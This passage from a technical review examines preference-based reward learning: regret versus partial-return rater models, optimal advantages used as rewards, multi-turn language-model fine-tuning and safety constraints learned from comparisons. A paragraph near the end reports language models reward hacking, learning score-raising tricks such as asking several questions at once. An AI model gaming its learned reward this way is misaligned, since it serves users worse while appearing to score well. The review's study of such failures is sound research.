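The regret model produced near-optimal policies in more of the worlds at every dataset size, with and without noise. For each combination of dataset size and label type, Knox and colleagues also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the two learners' scores in each world and checks whether the differences favor one learner more than chance would explain. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 86% of these tests and at the 0.01 level in 57%. The regret model also did better in most conditions on the easier standard of beating random driving, though in some the two models were almost equal.

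Much of the explanation is probably that labels based on partial return often contain no information. On plain road, all three-move clips that don't end the trip have the same partial return, so the simulated rater chooses between them at random. A rater who judges by regret favours the more direct clip, so the label carries information about where the vehicle should go.

The partial return model also has trouble with trips of different lengths, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues report that it performed catastrophically in grid worlds like these unless they worked around the problem. Clips that end early help, because the labels then carry some information about the constant. For example, if one clip ends at the destination after one move and another keeps driving for all three, adding 2 to the reward of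 every move raises the first total by 2 and the second by 6. Some random clips end early, but in a large grid few will reach the destination.

The researchers also handicapped the regret learner slightly. From the ready-made policies it uses to estimate optimal values, they removed every policy that was optimal for the true reward, since a developer would be unlikely to have one. They tuned both learners on a single map with simulated labels and then used the same settings everywhere. Every action in the 100 worlds has a deterministic result, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the regret model that removes the effect of luck.

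### A linear program with perfect raters

Kim and colleagues compared the linear program with Bradley-Terry fitting on error-free labels. Each task had ten states and two actions. The first action always earned a reward of 1.0 and the second 0.9, and the probabilities of moving between states were random. The simulated rater saw pairs of 20-step clips in which the agent chose its actions at random, and always preferred the clip with the higher total discounted reward. For each sample size, the researchers repeated the experiment 200 times with new transition probabilities.

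The error score compares the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the one that is optimal for the learned reward. It adds up the differences in how often they use each combination of state and action, so it runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. If the agent visits all ten states equally often and the learned reward leads to the wrong action in one of them, the error is about 0.2, but the policy loses only about 1% of the reward. Even a policy that chooses the wrong action everywhere, with an error of 2, collects 90% of the best possible total, so a large error in this experiment means many wrong actions but never a large loss of reward.

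In Kim and colleagues' plots, the linear program's error fell quickly as the number of comparisons grew, while the Bradley-Terry method's error fell more slowly. They take this as a sign that Bradley-Terry fitting can be inefficient, or even fail, when raters don't follow that model.

The simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher discounted total, even though the totals in a typical pair were both about 12 and differed by only about 0.17, or 1.4%. A rater who followed the Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards would pick the better clip only about 54% of the time. The linear program in this test required every preferred clip's total to be at least 0.01 higher than the other clip's, so with the Bradley-Terry rater's labels, there would soon be no reward that satisfied all its constraints. The choice of rater therefore matters at least as much here as the choice of method.

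The comparison method was a pessimistic version of Bradley-Terry fitting. It builds a set of plausible rewards around the best fit and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across that set. It also appears to use the same limit on the length of the reward vector as the theoretical example in which fitting picked the wrong action. Under that limit, even a reward with the true proportions could predict the rater's choice on a typical pair with only about 68% confidence, although the rater was never wrong. The pessimism, the limit or the logistic curve could explain the slower progress, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

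In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations from a simulated expert that chose the better action only 52% of the time. Linear programs generally beat an existing maximum-likelihood method for learning from demonstrations, and adding comparisons improved the results further. The rater gave either a simple choice or a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of preference, and the numbers helped more than the simple choices.

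That last finding may have little to do with the extra detail in the numbers. According to the paper's appendix, the simple choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, so nearly half of them would have been wrong. The numbers were random but always had the correct sign. The learner that received numbers also used a tolerance for the expert's mistakes ten times as large as the one used with simple choices. A test that isolates the benefit of the extra detail would need both kinds of rater to make mistakes equally often.

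### Noisy and noiseless labels in EARS

The tests of EARS, which learns from imagined trajectories, come closest to comparing the two error assumptions in realistic tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulators for setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling ten self-driving vehicles on a highway. Each task had two true rewards. In the pandemic task, for example, both penalise critical cases, strict rules and sudden rule changes, but one adds a political penalty for tightening the rules when infections are low.

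Training a policy in these simulators is expensive, so the researchers scored rewards by how they rank trajectories. They took 500 trajectories from different stages of training a policy on the true reward and ranked them by the true reward and by the learned one. The score is the Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

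A score of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, a score of 0.9 means that the two rewards order 95% of the 124,750 pairs the same way. The score is less informative about how a policy will behave, because training searches for the trajectories with the highest learned reward, and a ranking can order almost all pairs correctly but still misplace the top trajectories.

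One version of EARS learned from 1,000 noiseless labels with the linear program, and the other learned from 2,000 Bradley-Terry labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss. When the true reward was the average speed of traffic, both scored 0.90, with a standard error of 0.09 over three runs, which are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. This is also an easy case, since one feature captures the whole objective and a language model that wrote a reward function from a realistic description scored 0.94.

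With 2,000 Bradley-Terry labels, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two glucose rewards. These results depended heavily on the features the language models had designed. With the simulator's raw observations as features instead, the glucose scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. The researchers suggest that the method for choosing questions tended to choose pairs that differed in irrelevant variables, where the candidate rewards disagreed a great deal but the answers were useless.

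Even a clear win for either version wouldn't show which learning rule is better, because the two differ in four ways at once:

- The noiseless labels contain no mistakes. The researchers scaled the noisy labels so that, across the evaluation trajectories, the average probability of a correct answer was 0.9.
- The version with noisy labels had twice as many of them.
- The linear program asked about pairs on which the feasible rewards disagreed most. The Bradley-Terry version trained ten small neural networks and asked about pairs on which their predicted probabilities varied most.
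- The linear program returned any weights that satisfied the constraints, while the Bradley-Terry version minimised a loss.

To isolate the effect of the learning rule, an experiment would give both methods the same pairs with the same labels, once with labeling errors and once without. The test with errors matters most for human raters, and the linear program in EARS would need slack variables to handle those errors.

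The labels also came from a substitute for the true reward. The true reward scores real steps in the simulator, and imagined trajectories have no such steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fitted a second function that scores feature totals, so that its ranking of the 500 evaluation trajectories matched the true reward's as closely as possible. The labels thus already contained information about those trajectories. Both versions of EARS benefited equally, but the language models that wrote rewards directly did not have this advantage.

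The researchers also compared EARS with two methods that learn from real trajectories. EARS needed far fewer labels than standard reward learning and usually matched or beat a method that only learns to rank trajectories. However, standard reward learning was difficult in this setup because its neural network received the observations from every step joined together. For glucose, that meant 5,760 steps with 96 numbers each, or more than half a million inputs.

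In another experiment, a language model replaced the true reward as the rater and labelled the pairs based on a description of the objectives. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend the noiseless assumption for this case. With a realistic description, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the glucose rewards, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 for a language model that wrote the reward function directly from the same text. On the more complicated of the two traffic rewards, which combines speed, safe distances and smooth driving, EARS did worse than direct prompting, which scored only 0.27. A more detailed description raised EARS to 0.20, with an equally large standard error. Constraints and majority votes cannot correct a rater that weighs the objectives wrongly.

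### Contrastive preference learning on robot tasks

Grid worlds are small enough to compute regret almost exactly. Hejna and colleagues tested whether the regret model also works at a larger scale, using CPL, which learns a policy from comparisons without learning a reward. They used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. For each task, they trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time and recorded 2,500 attempts. The clips for comparison were 64 steps long.

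The researchers labeled the clips by regret, which they calculated from the value estimates of a separate policy that had learned to succeed every time. The labels therefore followed the preference model that CPL assumes, although the learner had no access to the value estimates.

The experiments used two kinds of dataset. In the dense one, the simulated rater compared every clip with every other. For 2,500 clips, this comes to about 3.1 million comparisons, which would take a person nearly 3,500 hours at four seconds each. The sparse dataset had 20,000 clips but only one comparison for every two clips. These 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours at the same rate.

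The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward to the comparisons as if people judged by partial return and then trains a policy on that reward with an established algorithm for recorded data. With sparse comparisons and direct readings of the arm and object positions, CPL had the highest success rate among the methods without online data in five of the six tasks. It did better still with dense comparisons. When the policy's only input was camera images, CPL beat P-IQL in four tasks and tied in one when comparisons were dense, but the two were about equal in most tasks when comparisons were sparse. CPL's advantage was therefore smallest with the most realistic input and the number of labels closest to what people could provide.

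Hejna and colleagues also compared CPL with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have commonly used for language models. PPO didn't consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps of training in the simulator. They found PPO very sensitive to the setting that controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. CPL also consistently beat policies that imitated only the most successful recordings, so it had learned to do more than copy the best behaviour in its data.

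CPL's clearest advantages were its smaller size and shorter training time. When training from images, P-IQL needed four neural networks with a total of 9.6 million parameters and took 16.5 hours on one graphics card. CPL needed only a policy, with 2.1 million parameters, and took 10.2 hours. The success rates for all methods are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each method's best average over eight checkpoints, and a developer without access to the true results wouldn't know when to stop training.

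CPL and P-IQL both learned from regret-based labels, so these experiments compare two ways of turning the same labels into a policy and provide little evidence about which preference model is better. CPL is the simpler method. Hejna and colleagues argue that regret-based labels should even help P-IQL, because the reward it learns from them approximates the optimal advantage, which gives immediate feedback on every action.

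Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on comparisons by real people. The clips showed simulated robots walking or hopping, and each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons. CPL needs more, so they first trained a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. In the table, a score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. Preference Transformer learns a reward with a more elaborate neural network and then trains a policy on that reward.

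| Dataset | Human comparisons | CPL | Preference Transformer | P-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert recordings | 100 | 109.2 | 110.2 | 99.9 |
| Walker, recordings from training | 500 | 48.3 | 76.6 | 71.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert recordings | 100 | 109.1 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Hopper, recordings from training | 500 | 72.4 | 78.9 | 60.2 |

The averages are 88.1 for Preference Transformer, 84.8 for CPL and 80.1 for P-IQL. CPL won clearly in one case and lost badly in another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the bad result came from a rater who followed rules planned in advance and so may not have judged by regret. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result and didn't measure how well the regret model fitted any of these raters. The experiment is also a weak test of the regret model because CPL relied on a second model for most of its labels.

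### The missing direct comparison

None of these experiments compares regret-based and constraint-based learning on the same labels. The table shows which learning rules were tested on each type of simulated label in the main experiments. It omits runs with demonstrations and runs with a language model as the rater.

| Labels based on | Learner assumes regret and a logistic curve | Learner assumes partial return and a logistic curve | Learner uses inequalities on partial return |
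|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Grid worlds, robot arm | Robot arm | None |
| Partial return with errors | None | Grid worlds, EARS | None |
| Partial return without errors | None | Grid worlds, ten-state tasks | Ten-state tasks, EARS |

The ten-state tasks also belong in the first row, by accident. The best action earns 1.0 in every state, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the optimal value is 20 everywhere. Choosing the second action lowers the reward by 0.1 and has a regret of 0.1. Two clips therefore differ by the same amount under both scores. A rater who judged by regret would have given Kim and colleagues the same labels, and their linear program would have done just as well. Because the two scores always agree in these tasks, the results can't show which one a learner should use.

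EARS in its present form could not be used for the comparison, because its imagined trajectories have no first or last state and no individual actions from which to calculate an optimal value or an advantage.

The grid worlds of Knox and colleagues would suit this comparison better, because the two scores often disagree there and the reward depends on only a few weights. A fair test would generate every kind of label in the table for the same pairs of clips and train all three learners on each set. The inequality method would need slack for the labels with errors, and researchers would have to set the amount without using the true reward, since they wouldn't know it with human raters. They would then evaluate each learner by the true reward its policy collects. A fourth learner could apply inequalities to regret. This is hard in general because the feasible set need not be convex, but with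 so few weights a computer could check a large sample of candidate rewards. Including this learner would show whether any difference came from the score or from the treatment of errors.

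## What a learned reward means if people judge by regret

When people compared clips from the delivery game that Knox and colleagues designed, the regret model predicted their choices better than the partial return model did. Yet developers have used algorithms that assume partial return to train simulated robots and some of the most capable language models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why these algorithms can still work. If people judge by regret, the standard procedure learns the optimal advantage of each action and then mistakenly uses it as a reward, but this often does surprisingly little harm.

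### One loss, two readings

Both preference models add up a score over the steps of each segment and pass the difference through the logistic curve. With $g(s,a)$ as the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$, both have the form

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\text{first}} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\text{second}} g(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

In the partial return model, $g$ is the reward, and in the regret model it is the optimal advantage. The same training program adjusts $g$ in both cases until the predicted choices match the real ones, so $g$ comes to approximate whatever quantity the raters were adding up.

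The warehouse robot's moves toward and away from its dock have optimal advantages of 0 and −2, so if raters judge by regret, training pushes their learned scores 2 apart. A developer who assumes raters judge by partial return will treat these scores as rewards and train the robot to maximize their total, while one who assumes regret can skip that training and have the robot take the highest-scoring action in each state.

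### Why an exact advantage works as a reward

Suppose the learned scores equal the optimal advantages exactly. The best action in every state then has a score of 0 and all worse actions have negative scores. No policy can collect a positive total, and a policy that always takes a best action collects 0. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0 under the new reward, and the expected total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

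$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma\cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The action with the highest total has the highest advantage and is also the best action under the true reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ only multiplies zero, so choosing the wrong $\gamma$ doesn't change the optimal policies.

The proof works only if delay lowers the return in the true task. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for docking, moves carry no penalty, and there is no discounting. Rolling away then has an advantage of 0, because the robot can still dock later. A robot that circles forever has a total advantage of 0, the best possible, but never gets the 10. A penalty for each move or a discount factor below 1 in the true task rules this out.

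Using advantages as rewards can even make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding the change in any function of the state to the reward, a technique known as reward shaping, doesn't change the optimal policies. They recommended the optimal value $V^*$ as a particularly good function. When the robot is three squares from its dock, the shaped reward is −1 + (−2) − (−3) = 0 for a move toward it and −1 + (−4) − (−3) = −2 for a move away. These are the optimal advantages. The true reward is −1 for every move, so the robot only discovers which way to go by reaching the dock, whereas the shaped reward penalizes each wrong move immediately.

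Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 grid worlds using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the values of actions by trial and error. It learned faster from both the exact advantages and advantages estimated from 100,000 noiseless regret-based comparisons than from the true reward. All the differences were significant (p < 0.00003). Taking the action with the highest estimated advantage did better still, since it required no trial and error.

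The setup somewhat favours using advantages as rewards. According to the paper's 2023 preprint, Knox and colleagues tuned Q-learning's settings on ten learned advantage functions. They also started all its value estimates at 0, which is already the correct value of every best action when the rewards are the exact advantages.

### Loops and early exits

Scores learned in practice contain errors, and an unknown added constant is especially harmful. As with partial returns, comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine this constant, so the best action in each state may not score 0. The constant doesn't affect an agent that picks the action with the highest score, but it may badly mislead an agent that adds up scores over a trip.

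If training adds 1.5 to the robot's scores, a move toward the dock scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. Rolling back and forth then gains 1 point every two moves, so a robot that treats the scores as rewards will never dock. Adding −2 instead can make the robot quit too early. Suppose it is five squares from the dock and can abandon its trip for a true penalty of 10. The optimal advantage of giving up is −10 − (−5) = −5, so its learned score is −7. Driving to the dock scores −2 five times, for a total of −10, so the robot gives up even though the drive's true penalty is only 5. In both cases, picking the highest score at each step would take the robot to the dock.

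Errors that vary between states can cause the same problem. When every action has one possible result and there is no discounting, the exact advantages around a loop add up to the loop's true reward, because the loop starts and ends in the same state and the state values cancel. Scores with errors can add up to a positive total around a loop whose true reward is negative.

Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that the loop with the highest learned total would determine how the agent fails. If that total is positive, an agent that treats the scores as rewards will avoid ending the task, and if it is negative, the agent will seek an ending. Either is a problem only when the optimal policy does the opposite. (A table in the paper lists the better algorithm for each case the wrong way round, judging by the reasoning beside it.)

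In their preprint, Knox and colleagues report 1,080 runs in 90 grid worlds of at most ten squares, with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons per run. In a third of the worlds, the optimal policy was never to finish. In 1,005 runs, treating the scores as rewards and picking the highest-scoring action performed equally well. Of the 75 runs where they differed, 73 matched the prediction, and in the other two both policies were nearly optimal. The prediction came from an analysis of 90 such worlds, apparently the same ones, so this isn't a fully independent test. They also can't yet explain what determines whether the best loop's total score is positive or negative, so a developer can't tell in advance which failure to expect.

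They fix this by continuing clips past the end of the task. After the robot docks, the clip shows it staying in a finished state, where each step has a fixed score of 0. Suppose the robot docks on its first move in one clip and stays there for two more steps, while in another it makes three good moves toward a distant dock. Both clips have a regret of 0, so raters will split evenly between them. If training has added a constant $c$ to the score of every real move, the clips score $c$ and $3c$, which predicts an even split only if $c = 0$.

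Knox and colleagues compared datasets with and without such clips in 30 larger grid worlds, using three-step clips and simulated raters who judged by regret without error. Including such clips moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not to 0, at every dataset size (p < $10^{-7}$). Agents that used the scores as rewards did significantly better at every size except the smallest, 300 comparisons (p < 0.0007). Agents that picked the action with the highest score were barely affected. (The figure's caption attributes the improvement to this second group, but the text and the mathematics both suggest it was the first.) Results were similar when the labels had logistic errors.

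Another option is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, which makes the maximum 0. This removed every difference between the two methods in 90 small worlds. The researchers still advise against it, because it can ruin a reward learned from raters who judge by partial return. Suppose a robot loses 1 point of reward by entering a room where its only action earns 10. The subtraction turns the 10 into 0, so entering the room is no longer worthwhile.

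If raters judge by regret, picking the move with the highest score is simpler and safer than planning ahead. But it fails if they judge by partial return, because all the robot's moves then score −1 and it has no reason to choose one direction over another. An agent that plans ahead with the same scores can find the dock, provided the data determine the constant. Planning can therefore work with either kind of rater, which may be why the standard procedure has been so successful. If so, its success is weak evidence about how people judge.

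### Responses, conversations and discounting

In language-model fine-tuning, each segment is usually a single response to the conversation so far. Developers treat each response as a bandit problem, a single choice followed by a reward, and train the model to produce high-scoring responses without counting rewards from later turns. Knox and colleagues find this approach in the work behind ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2.

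A conversation with a chatbot usually has several turns, and each response affects later turns. If the learned score is a reward, maximising it one response at a time is optimal for the whole conversation only under special conditions, such as a discount factor of 0, which Knox and colleagues call an arbitrary assumption. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for later turns, so picking the highest-scoring response is optimal whatever the discount factor.

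For example, a user might ask where to park a van without naming the city. A guess gets a reward of 2 and ends the conversation. Asking which city they mean gets 0 at that turn but leads to an answer with a reward of 5. Without discounting, the optimal advantage is 2 − 5 = −3 for the guess and 0 for the question. A rater who judges by partial return picks the guess 88% of the time, but one who judges by regret picks the question 95% of the time. The same program trains the model to guess on the first rater's choices and to ask on the second's.

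In a talk titled *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) proposed that annotators judge by regret and that engineers apply the regret model without knowing it. He acknowledged the objection that the distinction hardly matters if the algorithm is the same. For one-response comparisons, the data, the loss and the trained model are identical under either interpretation.

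Whether the criticism of the discount factor applies depends on what developers are trying to optimise. If they only want the best next response, the earlier conversation is just context, and there is no sequential task to discount. Knox's discount factor of zero applies between one response and the next. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that virtually all implementations use a discount factor of 1, but it is describing rewards for the tokens (short pieces of text) within a response, so the two claims don't conflict.

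The interpretations lead to different algorithms when raters compare segments with several responses. With a discount factor of 0, partial return counts only the first response, while the regret model adds up the advantages of all the responses. The interpretations also differ when conditions change. An advantage learned when users answer follow-up questions may be wrong for users who don't reply, whereas a reward for solving the user's problem could still be useful.

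A developer who adds up single-response scores over a conversation could also run into the robot's loop problem. Comparisons of responses to the same prompt don't determine the average score. If most responses happen to score above 0, the model can raise its total by prolonging the conversation. If most score below 0, it can do so by ending the conversation early. This is an inference from the grid-world results, and nobody appears to have tested it in conversations.

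### Do raters look ahead?

Clarifying questions are a useful test of the regret model because their benefit comes in later turns. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, observe that language models often answer ambiguous requests by assuming one meaning. They suspect that raters who see only the next response find it hard to judge how useful a question will be and prefer a complete answer, even a presumptuous one. If so, these raters either don't follow the regret model or follow it with inaccurate expectations of later turns.

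To address this, the researchers labelled clarifying questions by the answers they led to. For each ambiguous query, they generated six questions, had simulated users reply, and checked whether the model's next answer matched what each user wanted. They then trained on these labels with direct preference optimization. For comparison, they ranked the same questions with an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences.

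The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the expected answers it found. A perfect score is 100.

| Base model | No preference training | Single-turn reward model | Labels from simulated later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

If the single-turn reward model had learned accurate advantages, looking ahead to later turns should have added little. But the labels from later turns also used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. The comparisons were also between clarifying questions, not between asking and answering. The results suggest that single-turn scores miss some later value, but they don't show how human raters judge a question.

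Raters may also look ahead without imagining the best possible continuation. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues against equating negated regret with optimal advantage. It defines regret as the gap between the optimal value and the return expected if the policy that produced the segment continues. Suppose the robot moves from three squares away from the dock to two, but its policy then takes eight more moves to arrive. Its expected total is −9 and the optimal value is −3, so its regret is 6 under this definition, even though the move was optimal.

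If raters judge this way, the learned score for a response reflects how well a particular model would continue the conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring response in each state improves on that model, as long as all the scores are based on the same model's continuations, but it may not produce the best possible policy. The claim that fine-tuning maximises an optimal advantage therefore holds only if raters think ahead and expect excellent later responses.

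Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build this definition into a training method called RePO. They write the regret of a step as

$$-\alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} - D\right)$$

The logarithm is the score from direct preference optimization, and $D$ measures how far the policy that produced the text diverges from the optimal policy in later steps. A good step followed by poor ones therefore has higher regret than the same step followed by good ones.

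On the MATH benchmark, a model with four billion parameters answered 65.5% of problems correctly after RePO and 56.7% after direct preference optimization. In another experiment in the paper, the same model scored 63.7% on MATH after direct preference optimization, which would reduce RePO's gain from 8.8 points to 1.8. KTO, a method based on people's aversion to losses rather than on regret, scored 67.4%. It also beat RePO on Arena-Hard, a test of general responses, by 63.9 to 60.1.

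These results don't show that people judge by regret. For the mathematics training, the researchers labelled correct solutions as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected. For general responses, they used synthetic preference data. The steps were parts of a single response, not turns in a conversation with a user.

### Training over several turns

Some newer methods learn a score for each turn that includes the turn's later effects. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write code or design web pages with a simulated human collaborator over at most ten rounds. The collaborator knows details that the model has to ask for, and the reward comes only at the end. The method fits a score for each turn using a Bradley-Terry loss on whole conversations, treats it as an advantage, and uses it as that turn's reward. This raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over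 other multi-turn methods.

Knox and colleagues say something close to this happens by accident, but here the researchers do it deliberately. The advantage is relative to the current policy rather than an optimal one, and the score comes from a model that can see the reference solution during training. The results show that turn-level advantages are useful for training, but they don't show that ordinary raters provide them.

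Other researchers treat each turn's score as a reward and add the scores of later turns to it. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does this with a discount factor. If three turns earn 0, 0 and 1 and the factor is 0.9, their totals are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the first turn gets credit for the eventual success. This makes sense if the scores are rewards, but if they were exact optimal advantages, the first turn's own score would already reflect what it made possible.

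Direct preference optimization also needs changes for multi-turn conversations. Its usual derivation relies on a normalising term that depends on the state and cancels when two responses follow the same prompt. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) points out that the term does not cancel over several turns, because the conversations pass through different states. The regret-based derivation of contrastive preference learning avoids this problem because an optimal advantage already subtracts each state's value.

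Evidence from 2026 suggests that today's single-turn scores are poor substitutes for optimal advantages. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) treats it as known that models trained on next-turn rewards improve the immediate turn but make the overall conversation worse. Training on exact optimal advantages wouldn't have this effect. However, training over several turns wasn't enough to solve the problem. The model still learned tricks that raised its score, such as asking several questions at once, and many of these tricks also appeared in single-turn training. Short-sighted raters could explain the neglect of later turns, but the tricks point to errors in the learned score, which would be harmful whether the score is interpreted as a reward or as an optimal advantage.

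Researchers could test this directly by showing all raters the same two responses and varying only what they tell raters about the future. They could tell one group that the user will answer a follow-up question and another that the user is about to leave. If raters judge by the immediate reward, both groups should choose alike. If they judge by regret, the first group should choose clarifying questions more often. Researchers could also vary how capable they say the assistant will be in later turns, to learn whether raters imagine the best continuation or a realistic one.

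To test whether the learned scores are rewards or optimal advantages, researchers could train one model to maximise the score of each response and another to maximise the total over a conversation. Both should do equally well if the scores are exact optimal advantages, but the second should handle whole conversations better if they are rewards. Every conversation would need the same number of turns, so that neither model could raise its total by prolonging the conversation or ending it early.

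## Learning safety constraints from comparisons

A safety constraint limits the cost a policy may incur while it maximises reward, unlike the inequalities in Kim and colleagues' linear program, which restrict the reward function.

### A limit instead of a penalty

Li and colleagues state the problem in its standard form. Every step earns a reward $r$ and incurs a cost $c$, and the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

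$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. The limit applies to the average over many trips, so a single trip may exceed it.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. Suppose the warehouse robot can drive in three ways, and its average cost must not exceed 3.5.

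| Driving style | Reward per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 1 |
| Brisk | 10 | 3 |
| Reckless | 12 | 5 |

With a penalty of 1.5 per unit of cost, the three styles score 4.5, 5.5 and 4.5, so the robot drives briskly and stays within the limit. If the warehouse gets busier and every reward doubles, the same penalty gives scores of 10.5, 15.5 and 16.5. The robot then drives recklessly, and its cost of 5 exceeds the limit of 3.5. The developer still wants the same limit but has to retune the penalty to enforce it.

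A fixed penalty also can't single out the best policy here. With the original rewards, the robot does best by driving briskly on three trips in four and recklessly on the fourth, for an average reward of 10.5 and a cost of exactly 3.5. The robot always drives recklessly if the penalty is below 1 and never does if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two styles and every mixture of them score the same.

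Algorithms for the constrained problem often use a penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, that they adjust during training. They raise it while the average cost is above the limit and lower it, but never below zero, while the average cost is under the limit.

### Comparisons leave the level open

When raters compare trips by safety, the Bradley-Terry formula with its sign reversed predicts that a trip with a cost of 1 beats a trip with a cost of 3 in 88% of comparisons. It predicts the same rate for trips with costs of 4 and 6, because the gap is again 2. If the limit is 3.5, both trips in the first pair are safe and both in the second are unsafe. A learner can't determine which pair is the safe one from these comparisons, however many it has.

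Reward learning can ignore a constant added to every trip, but a safety constraint can't.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) points out the same problem for language models, where one could even add a different constant for each prompt. It mentions that comparisons can determine whether a new policy beats a reference policy by a required amount. But meeting that requirement doesn't ensure safety, since a policy can be much safer than a dangerous reference and still be dangerous.

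The usual remedy is to also ask raters whether each trip is safe. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) did this for language models. According to *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), it uses separate comparisons for reward and cost, plus a safety label for every response. The reward comparisons cover helpfulness and the cost comparisons cover harmlessness. Safe RLHF fits a reward model and a cost model to this feedback, both under the Bradley-Terry assumption, then trains the language model with a constrained algorithm.

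Li and colleagues treat a safety label as one more comparison, between the trip and an imaginary trip that sits exactly at the limit. They give the imaginary trip a learned cost of 0, so the formula becomes

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat{C}}}$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the trip's learned cost. With a true limit of 3.5, trips with costs of 1 and 3 should get learned costs of −2.5 and −0.5, and trips with costs of 4 and 6 should get 0.5 and 2.5. The labels therefore separate the two pairs that comparisons could not.

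### Why the size of a violation matters

A cost model can rank every trip correctly and get every safety label right, yet still classify an unsafe policy as safe. Suppose nine of a robot's trips cost 2 each and the tenth costs 30. The average is 4.8, which is over the limit of 3.5. A learned cost of −1 for each of the nine and 3 for the tenth ranks and labels all ten correctly, but its average is −0.6, which is below the model's limit of 0. The error arises because the model underestimates how far the tenth trip exceeds the limit.

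Li and colleagues argue that standard Bradley-Terry models tend to underestimate the average safety cost, which lets the policy take too many risks. The learned costs tend to have a roughly symmetric distribution, whereas real safety costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few trips have very large costs, because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous spot a moment later.

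They also object to judging cost models by prediction accuracy alone. A model can rank trips correctly while giving them all nearly the same cost, but a policy learns slowly from such small differences.

The averages don't have to be underestimated, because the rate of logistic errors depends on the gap in cost, so the gap's size can be estimated from it, just as with rewards. But the simulated raters in Li and colleagues' control tasks never make errors, and human errors would hardly help with the worst trips. A logistic rater comparing the trips with costs of 2 and 30, a gap of 28, errs less than once in a trillion comparisons.

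### Margins between good, bad and very bad

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, had already objected that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't capture how much better one choice is than another. In their example, a robot can cross a grid by a good route, a route through a forbidden square, or a route through a slightly worse forbidden square. Someone compares each pair of routes, but the answers alone don't show that the good route is much better than the other two.

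Their solution is to ask the person roughly how the differences compare. The procedure has four steps:

1. The person sorts recorded trips into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Every trip in a better group counts as preferred to every trip in a worse one, so a few groups produce many comparisons.
2. The person estimates a ratio, for instance that the step from bad to very bad is four times as large as the step from good to bad.
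3. The algorithm subtracts a margin $m$ from the preferred trip's score inside the logistic function. A preferred trip with a lead of 2 normally has a predicted probability of 0.88. With a margin of 3, the probability falls to 0.27, so fitting the answer requires a larger lead.
4. It tries several sets of margins and keeps the one whose learned rewards come closest to the person's ratio.

The algorithm is given part of the reward and has to learn the rest, which consists of the penalties. It uses a random search over possible penalties to estimate whether each one applies and how large it is. Papadimitriou and Brown treat their constraints as "soft", meaning that the robot may violate them but incurs the penalty. The method sets no limit on expected cost, so it avoids the problem of the missing level but has the drawbacks of a fixed penalty.

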